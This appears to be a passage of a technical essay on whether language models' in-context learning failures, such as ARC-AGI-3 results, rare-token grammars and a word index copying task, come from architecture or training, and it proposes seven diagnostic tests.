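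ARC Prize defends the standard harness, arguing that it provides everything needed to solve each game, that it treats every company's model alike, and that a truly general system should cope with it. The harness is a reasonable test of whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. But that ability does not bear on in-context generalisation, which is about whether a model can learn a rule from evidence in its prompt.

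### What changed besides size

Niu and colleagues forecast the effects of adding parameters and training steps. Testing that forecast on newer models would require models that differ only in those two ways, but the 2026 releases also vary in most other ways.

**Reinforcement learning.** After pretraining a model on text, developers now let it attempt tasks, then adjust its weights to favour attempts that succeed. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but does not say how much each contributed. Frieder gives more detail about a much smaller system. One of the two final entries for each benchmark used weights from reinforcement learning, and other gains came from the agents' workflow, the compression and faster inference. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

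Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models of the time. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format was public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers it plausible that the company trained on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual ones. The improvement was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, where Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3.

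In one of Ning's games, which used familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data specific to the genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game may be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad but much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

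If Ning is right, this is what one would expect from the small models trained on functions, which handled new combinations much better after a few combinations of the same kind were added to their training data. The old failure would then be due to training, and a high score on a well-known benchmark would overstate how well the model handles rules from outside the genre. The effect is not new. The preview version of o3 that scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with more computation, had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles, as ARC Prize disclosed. The o3 that OpenAI released the next year scored considerably lower.

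**Undisclosed designs.** The leading companies do not publish their models' architectures. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on language models alone, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it looked like a genuine advance, but that outsiders know little about how it works. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say whether Astra still uses an unchanged transformer, so its scores cannot show whether that architecture limited earlier models.

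ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) used "architecture" to mean the whole system, so its claim that "architecture is everything" does not show that the transformer itself was the limit. The post argued that no amount of extra computation would have got the same results from GPT-4, and that training a bigger version of the same thing on more data "is not enough". It guessed that o3 searched through possible lines of written reasoning when it answered. A transformer can do that with a different kind of training and more time to answer.

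### Compute and algorithms

Models improve from year to year through better algorithms as well as greater scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a model can do for a given amount of training computation, improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for the 18 months between o3's 3% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%, algorithmic efficiency would have increased about 15-fold (6^1.5 is 14.7).

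This counts against reading the ARC-AGI results as a success for scaling alone, and so against using them to refute Niu and colleagues, because their forecast was about more of the same and the companies did much more than scale. It gives the forecast little support either. "Algorithmic progress" covers anything that gets more out of the same compute, including better data and training methods, which address a training constraint, and changes to the network, which are changes of architecture. A single figure does not separate them.

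A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. By this rule, the largest Pythia model used about 2 × 10²² operations, and Llama 3.1 8B used more than 30 times as many despite being smaller. The two models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

### Unfamiliar tokens

The ARC-AGI tests are also limited because they express new rules in familiar symbols. A grid reaches the model as a long string of colour codes, drawn from 16 possibilities in ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI says its tokenizer turns each cell into about one token. A model encounters those few tokens constantly. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence about the task-configuration half of Niu and colleagues' claim, which covers long prompts, distractors and hidden rules, but almost no evidence about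 the half that concerns rare tokens.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested that half with invented languages, each consisting of the strings that a fixed grammar can produce. The main language uses the digits 1 to 9. Its lowest-level rules turn one symbol into "3 1" or "1 2 3", another into "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a third into "9 8 7" or "8 7". Higher rules arrange these blocks in permitted orders, several levels deep. The strings are new, so no model can have memorised them.

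Ghosh and colleagues showed the models correct strings with no instructions, then checked whether each model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with one wrong, missing or extra token. Their score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct string a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

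One study compared two ways of learning from the same strings, putting them in the prompt and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It tested 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning varied far more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the family averages were 0.59 for Llama 3, 0.61 for Pythia, 0.77 for Llama 2, and 0.78 for both Qwen and Mistral. OPT and Gemma fell between Pythia and Llama 2.

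Larger models did not consistently do better. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat the 12-billion one, Pythia 1B beat Pythia 2.8B, and Llama 2 7B beat the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on several times as much text. The largest model was the best of its family only for Qwen, Pythia and Llama 2. Llama 3.1 8B ranked near the bottom here, although it had been much better than Pythia at copying across gaps. A model's rank on one in-context test evidently does not carry over to another, even when both use meaningless strings.

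In the test that bears most directly on the dispute, Ghosh and colleagues changed the alphabet of the languages but kept the grammar. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the best in-context learners of the 18 models, the same languages written in digits, in Latin letters, and in under-trained tokens taken from Land and Bartolo's work on glitch tokens. Fine-tuning worked with all three alphabets. In-context learning varied much more and was worst on the under-trained tokens. Changing the tokens affected the results more than changing the grammar did.

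The dependence on tokens also appears in a 2024 model that is otherwise good at this kind of task, so it is not confined to Pythia or to copying. The cause is not that the transformer can't represent the language, because the same network handled it after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changes the embeddings of the tokens in question, so it removes the lack of exposure along with whatever else was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that had met those tokens often in pretraining would learn the language from its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that this exposure matters. They suggest that some of the odd rankings within model families arise because different pretraining recipes expose models to the same tokens to different degrees.

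Ghosh and colleagues altered between one and five rules of the grammar after the model had learned it. Fine-tuned and prompted models both did well only on the language with one altered rule. So changing the weights was no better than using the prompt for rules the model had not seen.

They expect models above 13 billion parameters to do better in context, but they did not test any. Such tests are also hard to run on the leading commercial models, because they require the probability of every token in a string, which companies rarely provide. The direct evidence on rare tokens therefore comes from open models that are small by 2026 standards, and nobody has run these tests on the models that produced the most impressive results.

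### Repeated tries

A high average score on a single run also doesn't show whether a model always fails the same questions or occasionally fails any of them. Suppose a model answers 97% of a benchmark's questions correctly on one try. If it always fails the same 3% and never fails the others, requiring five correct answers in a row to each question leaves its score at 97%. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each try, its score falls to 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The first model cannot do certain things, while the second has learned the task but doesn't do it correctly every time.

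Scores that keep the best of several runs are even less informative about such slips. Schema's 95.35% is partly such a score, because it uses the better of two runs for games where the first run went badly. A model that passes a test once in the most favourable setup shows that the limit is not absolute, but how often it fails in ordinary use has to be measured separately.

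## How to test whether a given limit is architectural

A researcher who finds an in-context failure can run seven tests to narrow down its cause. The first tests need few resources and may make the later ones unnecessary, so it makes sense to run them in order. The word index task, one of the weaknesses that Niu and colleagues measured, is a good example because other researchers have studied closely related tasks.

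### The word index task

The model sees lists of words, each followed by one word from the list, and has to infer which position to copy. An invented example:

> river candle seven market -> seven; grey ladder onion lamp -> onion; copper fish violin bread ->

Both examples copy the third word, so the answer is "violin". The table gives accuracy in per cent for lists of 20 words.

| Position to copy | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
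|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.3 | 14.6 | 48.3 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| 6th | 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 11th | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 16th | 0.8 | 8.4 | 19.5 |
| 19th | 7.7 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| 20th | 60.3 | 90.3 | 99.6 |

The scores form a lopsided U, highest at the end of the list and lowest in the first half. Picking a word at random would score 5%. At the sixth position, Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same, and Pythia 12B scored lower. Even in lists of four, Pythia 12B scored 77.8% on the first word and 90.1% on the last, but only 22.4% and 29.7% on the second and third.

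Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, found a similar curve when they moved the relevant information around in long prompts. They called this perhaps surprising, because attention can technically retrieve any token in the prompt.

### 1. Check that the prompt contains enough information

If the words in a list all differ, one example shows which position the answer came from, but not that the rule depends on position. For instance, "river candle seven market -> seven" could also come from a rule that picks the number. In a list of 20 words, a rule unrelated to position would pick the right word about one time in 20, so it would agree with three examples about once in 8,000 cases. Failure is therefore fair evidence against the model after three examples, but not after one.

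The researcher should then add more examples and state the rule in words ("copy the sixth word"). If accuracy climbs close to 100%, the original prompt caused the errors. Without the stated rule, the researcher can't tell whether the model failed to infer the position or failed to copy the word from it.

In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) stated the rule in the prompt. They gave three worked examples and then asked, for instance, for the item at the third position from the beginning. As a control, they asked how many items the list had, which Qwen3.5 9B always got right. On lists of 20 letters, the same model found the right item 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% of the time when counting from the end. Because the prompt stated the rule, ambiguity can't explain the low accuracy when counting from the end.

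Anyone who can prompt a model can run this test. Nobody has published it for the word index task, where the reported scores cover different list lengths and positions but not different numbers of examples.

### 2. Look for weights that do the task

A proof that no weights let the model perform the task would show that the limit is architectural, provided the proof covers the model's width, depth and prompt length. Finding weights that do perform the task rules out a limit on what the architecture can express.

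When all the lists have the same length, the word index task amounts to copying from a fixed distance. With 20 words and an arrow, the answer is the 22nd token of its example, so the first word is 21 tokens back, the sixth is 16 and the last is two. The model has to infer the distance from earlier answers and reuse it.

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, built a three-layer transformer by hand that makes this kind of choice. In their sequences each token depends on the one *k* places earlier, and the model has to work out *k* from the prompt:

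1. In the first layer, each token looks back at every candidate distance and records how well the token there explains it.
2. In the second layer, several heads collect these records from the whole prompt at the last position.
3. In the third layer, a head divides its attention among the candidate distances and copies what it finds.

The share of attention that distance *k* receives is

*w*ₖ = exp(β · *s*ₖ) / Σₘ exp(β · *s*ₘ)

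where *s*ₖ is the average evidence for distance *k* and β is the sharpness, as in the induction head built by hand.

The same design works for the word index task. Each answer word matches an identical word only at the right distance, so it adds evidence for that distance alone. The words in the lists match nothing, so they add the same evidence to every distance. The right distance therefore gets the most evidence, whether it leads to the first word or the sixth. This version needs 20 heads in the second layer to use all the evidence, and its vectors need a separate entry for every token and position, so it is far from anything a developer would train. It has only three layers, compared with 36 in the largest Pythia model. It still proves that attention layers can do the task equally well at every position in lists of a fixed length. Whether one set of weights could do it for lists of every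 length is an open question.

Trained language models seem to find items in another way, using something like an address for each place in the order that stays the same from one list to the next. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and measured how their internal state changed when the question switched from one fact to another. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added it to the state during a question about a new list of four facts. Qwen2.5 7B then answered with the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 36.2%, while random changes of the same size almost never worked.

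Addresses after the first few lie close together, which may be why the middle is weak. Suppose the state includes random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the nearest other address is a distance *d* away. Zhou proves that the chance of reaching the right fact is at most

1 − *Q*(*d* / 2σ)

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The limit is 99.9% if *d* is six times the noise, 84% if it is twice the noise and 69% if the two are equal. As with crowded embeddings, crowded addresses would point to a training constraint. The account doesn't cover everything, because Zhou found the first fact easiest to reach, whereas the last word is easiest in the word index task.

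### 3. Train the same architecture on the task

To check whether training can find good weights, researchers can train the same architecture on lists with the position chosen at random, then test it on words and list lengths left out of training. When D'Angelo and colleagues did this for their own task, ordinary three-layer transformers trained from scratch matched the hand-built one, but two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task.

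If further training removes a limit, that points to a training constraint, but if it doesn't, the recipe may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 70,000 questions about positions in lists, then tested them on Python expressions that pick an item out of a list. One recipe, LoRA, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. It raised Qwen3.5 4B from 32.2% to 70.8%, and from 17% to 71% on expressions that count from the end. The other recipe adjusted all the weights and reached only 36.2%. It also used a fifth as many passes over the data and a lower learning rate, so someone who had tried only this recipe could have mistaken its result for an architectural limit.

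Each of these runs took between half an hour and two hours on one or two H100 chips. An outsider can therefore run this test on any model with downloadable weights, but nobody has done it for Pythia or Llama on the word index task.

Testing new lengths matters because a model can learn a method tied to the positions it trained on. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a two-layer transformer learned to copy from a fixed distance on sequences of up to 16 tokens. On sequences of 48 tokens, a version with rotary encodings still copied perfectly. A version with a learned vector for each position fell to 37% accuracy, close to the one third of positions that had appeared in training. Testing new words matters too, because fine-tuning on a word also gives the model more exposure to it, as happened with the unfamiliar tokens in Ghosh and colleagues' work.

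### 4. Compare cases at equal exposure

The equivalent of token exposure for a list position is how often the model had to retrieve something from that position during training. In ordinary text, the model probably needs to look at the last few words far more often than at the sixth word of a list.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, controlled this quantity directly. They trained models with the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B architectures from scratch on lists of 64 random words. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. Another was to recall the last *n* words, with *n* drawn at random from 1 to 7. For that task, the models needed the last word in every trial, the fourth from the end in four trials out of seven on average, and nothing before the seventh from the end.

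Models trained to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly at every position, while those trained to recall the last few words recalled the latest ones best. When GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks at once, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped, while the Llama model's stayed nearly perfect. So the same architecture can produce a flat curve or a U-shaped one, depending on what it is trained to do. This evidence applies only partly to the word index task, because recalling a list in any order doesn't require the model to pick out one position.

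Architecture could not have caused the difference in recall between two releases of the Pythia models. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) measured recall by position in lists of 20 facts. All the Pythia models recalled the first facts best, but whether they also recalled the last ones well depended on the release.

Comparing positions at the same training step is a mistake because it leaves the ratio of their exposures unchanged, as it does for rare and common tokens. A better test, which an outsider could run, is to fine-tune an open model on lists that use each position equally often. If the U-shaped curve flattened, the mix of training text would explain the shape. If the middle stayed weak, the architecture or the optimisation would be the likelier cause. To test pretraining itself, someone would have to count how often the Pile requires each kind of look-up, and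 nobody has. Saved checkpoints can help show when a pattern appears. Using checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, Zhou found that the model organised questions by order of mention within its first 42 billion tokens of training, before it could answer them reliably.

### 5. Extend the scaling range and fit two curves

A forecast that scaling will not remove a weakness is a claim about the shape of a curve, so it needs a comparison between two shapes. Let *E* be the error rate and *N* the number of parameters. The curve with a zero floor is

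*E*(*N*) = *A* · *N*^−*k*

and the curve with a positive floor is

*E*(*N*) = *F* + *A* · *N*^−*k*

where *F* is the error that would remain at any size. One fits both curves to the smaller models and checks which predicts the larger ones better. If only the curve with a positive floor does so, the forecast has support. If both do equally well, the data can't show whether the weakness would disappear.

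Nobody has published this comparison for the word index task, but the Pythia scores allow a rough version. The table gives the error in per cent at the last position in lists of 20. Both fits are straight lines through the logarithms after a floor of 0 or 5 points is subtracted from the error.

| Model size | Measured error | Zero floor | Floor of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 39.7 | 48.3 | 51.8 |
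| 1B | 32.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| 1.4B | 43.1 | 26.8 | 25.6 |
| 2.8B | 14.8 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| 6.9B | 11.8 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| 12B | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 120B (predicted) | not tested | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Within the range of the data, the two curves differ by less than four points, and both are off by more than 16 points for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. At 120 billion parameters, one predicts 3.2% error and the other 6.1%. Testing 1,000 prompts would make sampling error small enough to distinguish these predictions, but one extra model would not settle the question, because individual models differ from both curves by as much as a factor of 1.6. The test requires several larger models, or several training runs at each size.

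The result depends even more on the choice of curve at the sixth position, where Pythia's accuracy was 0.3% at 410 million and 1 billion parameters, 0.9% at 1.4 and 2.8 billion, 1.8% at 6.9 billion and 3.0% at 12 billion. Fitting the zero-floor curve to the error gives a *k* of about 0.008, so halving the error would take roughly 10³⁹ times as many parameters. But accuracy grew about tenfold over this range, and if it followed a power law instead, it would reach 50% at around 730 billion parameters.

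Neither number is very reliable. An accuracy of 0.3% is three correct answers out of 1,000, and all these scores are below the 5% expected from choosing randomly from the list. The growth may mean only that larger models answer more often with some word from the list. Someone extending the range should therefore record the probability of the right word relative to the other words in the list.

Researchers outside the big companies can fit curves to an existing scaling suite, but few can afford to train the larger models needed to extend it. An extended suite should also vary model size and the amount of training text separately, because a fixed supply of text can itself produce a floor in the error.

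### 6. Change the architecture and keep the data

The reverse experiment keeps the text, tokenizer, model size and training length fixed and replaces one part of the network. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) is a good example. It tests the same kind of transformer on the same tasks with four different position encodings and with none.

Two later papers show how much the choice of position encoding can matter. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models trained on step-by-step search did better with rotary encodings than with absolute ones in 71 of 81 matched comparisons. Shifting every position index by 16 changed none of the 94,278 predictions made by one rotary model, but a quarter of those made by a model with absolute positions. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization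 of Transformers* (2026) describes another encoding that greatly improved copying at lengths outside the training range.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found the same U-shaped curve in Falcon Mamba 7B, which isn't a transformer, so the curve doesn't require attention. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other designs to recall lists of 64 words. A recurrent network, which reads the list from left to right and carries a summary forward, recalled the beginning best. T5, a transformer whose first half reads the list in both directions, showed no advantage for any position. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the advantage of early items comes largely from reading in one direction, which GPT-2, Pythia and Llama also do.

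They also disrupted attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content. Doing so removed the advantage of early items and damaged recall of the whole list, but did not affect recall of the last few words. This is the best evidence that part of the U-shaped recall curve comes from the architecture. But the GPT-2 models had recalled every position nearly perfectly when their training required it, so one-way reading creates a tendency that training can outweigh.

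These comparisons are looser than the design requires because T5 and the recurrent network differ in much more than reading direction, and Falcon Mamba was trained on different text from Pythia. A difference in the curve could therefore have several causes. Zhang and colleagues offer a more specific guess. Rotary encodings affect where a head attends but not what it copies, so a network may have difficulty subtracting one position from another, as counting from the end requires. Nobody has tested this by training two models that differ only in their position encoding and comparing their scores when counting from each end. Outside researchers could run small versions of this experiment, but running it at Llama's scale would take a developer.

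### 7. Let the model write out steps

All the word index scores come from tests where the model must name the word immediately, in a single pass. If a model with the same weights succeeds when it can reason first, the limit is specific to one-step answers. When reasoning, the model can number the list as it writes ("1 copper, 2 fish, 3 violin"), then find the word by matching its number.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen models on lists of letters, both without reasoning and with up to 256 tokens of it. With reasoning, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B's score rose from 63% to 94%, and most of the gain came from counting backwards. The models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained nothing or got slightly worse. Reasoning therefore doesn't help every model, and a small model's failure to benefit may reflect how it learned to reason. In their best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched off misnamed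 the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time.

Nobody has run the word index task with reasoning. The test needs only prompt access, so in practice it can be run much earlier. It belongs last in the argument because it tests how a model runs, while the other six tests concern what the model's weights can do and how they were learned.

### Outcomes and verdicts

| Step | Result that favours an architectural limit | Result that favours another cause | Word index task so far | Who can run it |
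|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | Still fails with many examples and a stated rule | Succeeds once the rule is clear | Not run; on a related task, failures remain when counting from the end | Anyone |
| 2. Weights | Proof that none exist at this size | Working weights | Weights exist for lists of fixed length | Anyone, on paper |
| 3. Direct training | Fails under many recipes | Succeeds on new words and lengths | Not run; fine-tuning helps on a related task | Outsiders, with open weights |
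| 4. Equal exposure | Middle stays weak when all positions occur equally often | Curve flattens | Not run; flat curve in small models on list recall | Outsiders, with open data or fine-tuning |
| 5. Scaling fits | Only a positive floor predicts larger models | A zero floor predicts them as well | Undecided; both fit at the last position | Outsiders can fit; developers can extend |
| 6. New architecture | Failure goes away only when the design changes | Failure appears in other designs too | Not run; a related curve appears without attention | Outsiders at small scale, developers at large |
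| 7. Reasoning | Still fails with ample steps | Succeeds, so the limit is on one-step answers | Not run; large gain for a larger model on a related task | Anyone |
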